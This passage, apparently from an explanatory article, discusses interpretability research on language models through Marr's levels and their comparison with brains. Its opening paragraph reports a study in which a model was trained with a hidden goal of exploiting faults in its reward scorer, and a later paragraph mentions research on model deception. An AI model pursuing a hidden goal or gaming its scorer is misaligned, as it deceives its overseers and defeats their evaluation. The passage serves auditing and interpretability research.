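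One such task comes close to a test that the chip experiment lacked, in which the investigators don't know the answer. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal, which was to get high scores from the system that rated its answers, even by exploiting known faults in the scoring. For example, it put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then tried to discover the goal. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But the successful teams could search the training data as well as inspect the network, so the result doesn't show how much the inspection helped.

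### Marr's levels for language models

Language models are easier than brains to study with Marr's approach, because people wrote down the task the network was trained on, while evolution left no such record. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, use the training task to predict mistakes. A model that has learned to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even if how common it is doesn't matter to the task.

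In tests, GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 percent of the time when it was 29, a number that people write less often. It also correctly decoded 51 percent of likely sentences written in a simple cipher and 13 percent of unlikely ones.

An invented example shows why this might happen. Suppose the letters in the list favour 29 over 30 by three to one, but 30 is ten times as common in text. By Bayes' rule, a system that predicts text should then favour 30 by ten to three. So a theory of the task explains a strange error without referring to units. But it doesn't explain how GPT-4 counts, and it applies equally to every network with the same training. Companies now also train models to solve problems, so predicting text is no longer the whole task.

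At the middle level, Ku and colleagues borrow methods from psychology. They gave GPT-4 a list of words such as "office", "parent", "salary" and "wedding" and asked it to match each one with Julia or Ben. It often matched Julia with home and weddings and Ben with offices and salaries. But when they asked directly whether women are bad at management, its answer warned against stereotypes. This kind of test works even when outsiders can't inspect every unit because a model's owners keep its weights secret, as they do for many of the leading models.

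He and colleagues show how the levels divide a question such as why a model deceives people. A researcher can ask what counts as lying and when it succeeds, how the model represents the truth and combines it with an intention to mislead, or which units do this. They found that most interpretability research had asked the last kind of question and neglected the first. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also sorts the research by Marr's levels, and concludes that mechanistic explanations are indispensable but so far are partial and cover only processes simpler than the models' most advanced abilities.

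### Where the comparison with brains fails

Researchers can do experiments on artificial networks that neuroscientists can hardly attempt on brains. They can record a network's activity for one sentence, insert part of that activity into the same network while it processes another sentence, and see exactly what changes. They can also repeat a sentence a thousand times without fatigue or learning affecting the results. A method that fails under these conditions will probably do no better in a brain, but a method that succeeds may work only because of these conditions.

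Artificial units also lack the spikes, dendrites and neuromodulators of biological neurons, and a language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. If a neuron is more like a small network than a single unit, the right comparison for one artificial unit might be a small part of a neuron.

Language models also learn from trillions of words, while a person needs about 10 to 100 million, according to estimates used by Griffiths and colleagues. People wrote the words that models learn from, so a model may resemble people just because it has learned what they write. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) discusses a thought experiment by the linguist Philip Resnik, in which aliens learn to produce language by reading everything that people have ever written, then let us examine their brains. We could learn a great deal about how the aliens produce sentences, but we would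 still have to study people to know whether they do it in the same way.

An artificial network and a brain may represent information in similar ways simply because their tasks have a similar structure. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A fly's brain represents the direction the fly is facing as a position on a ring. Days and directions both come back to where they started, so a circle is a good way to represent either. The similarity therefore doesn't show that the fly and the language model have any machinery in common.
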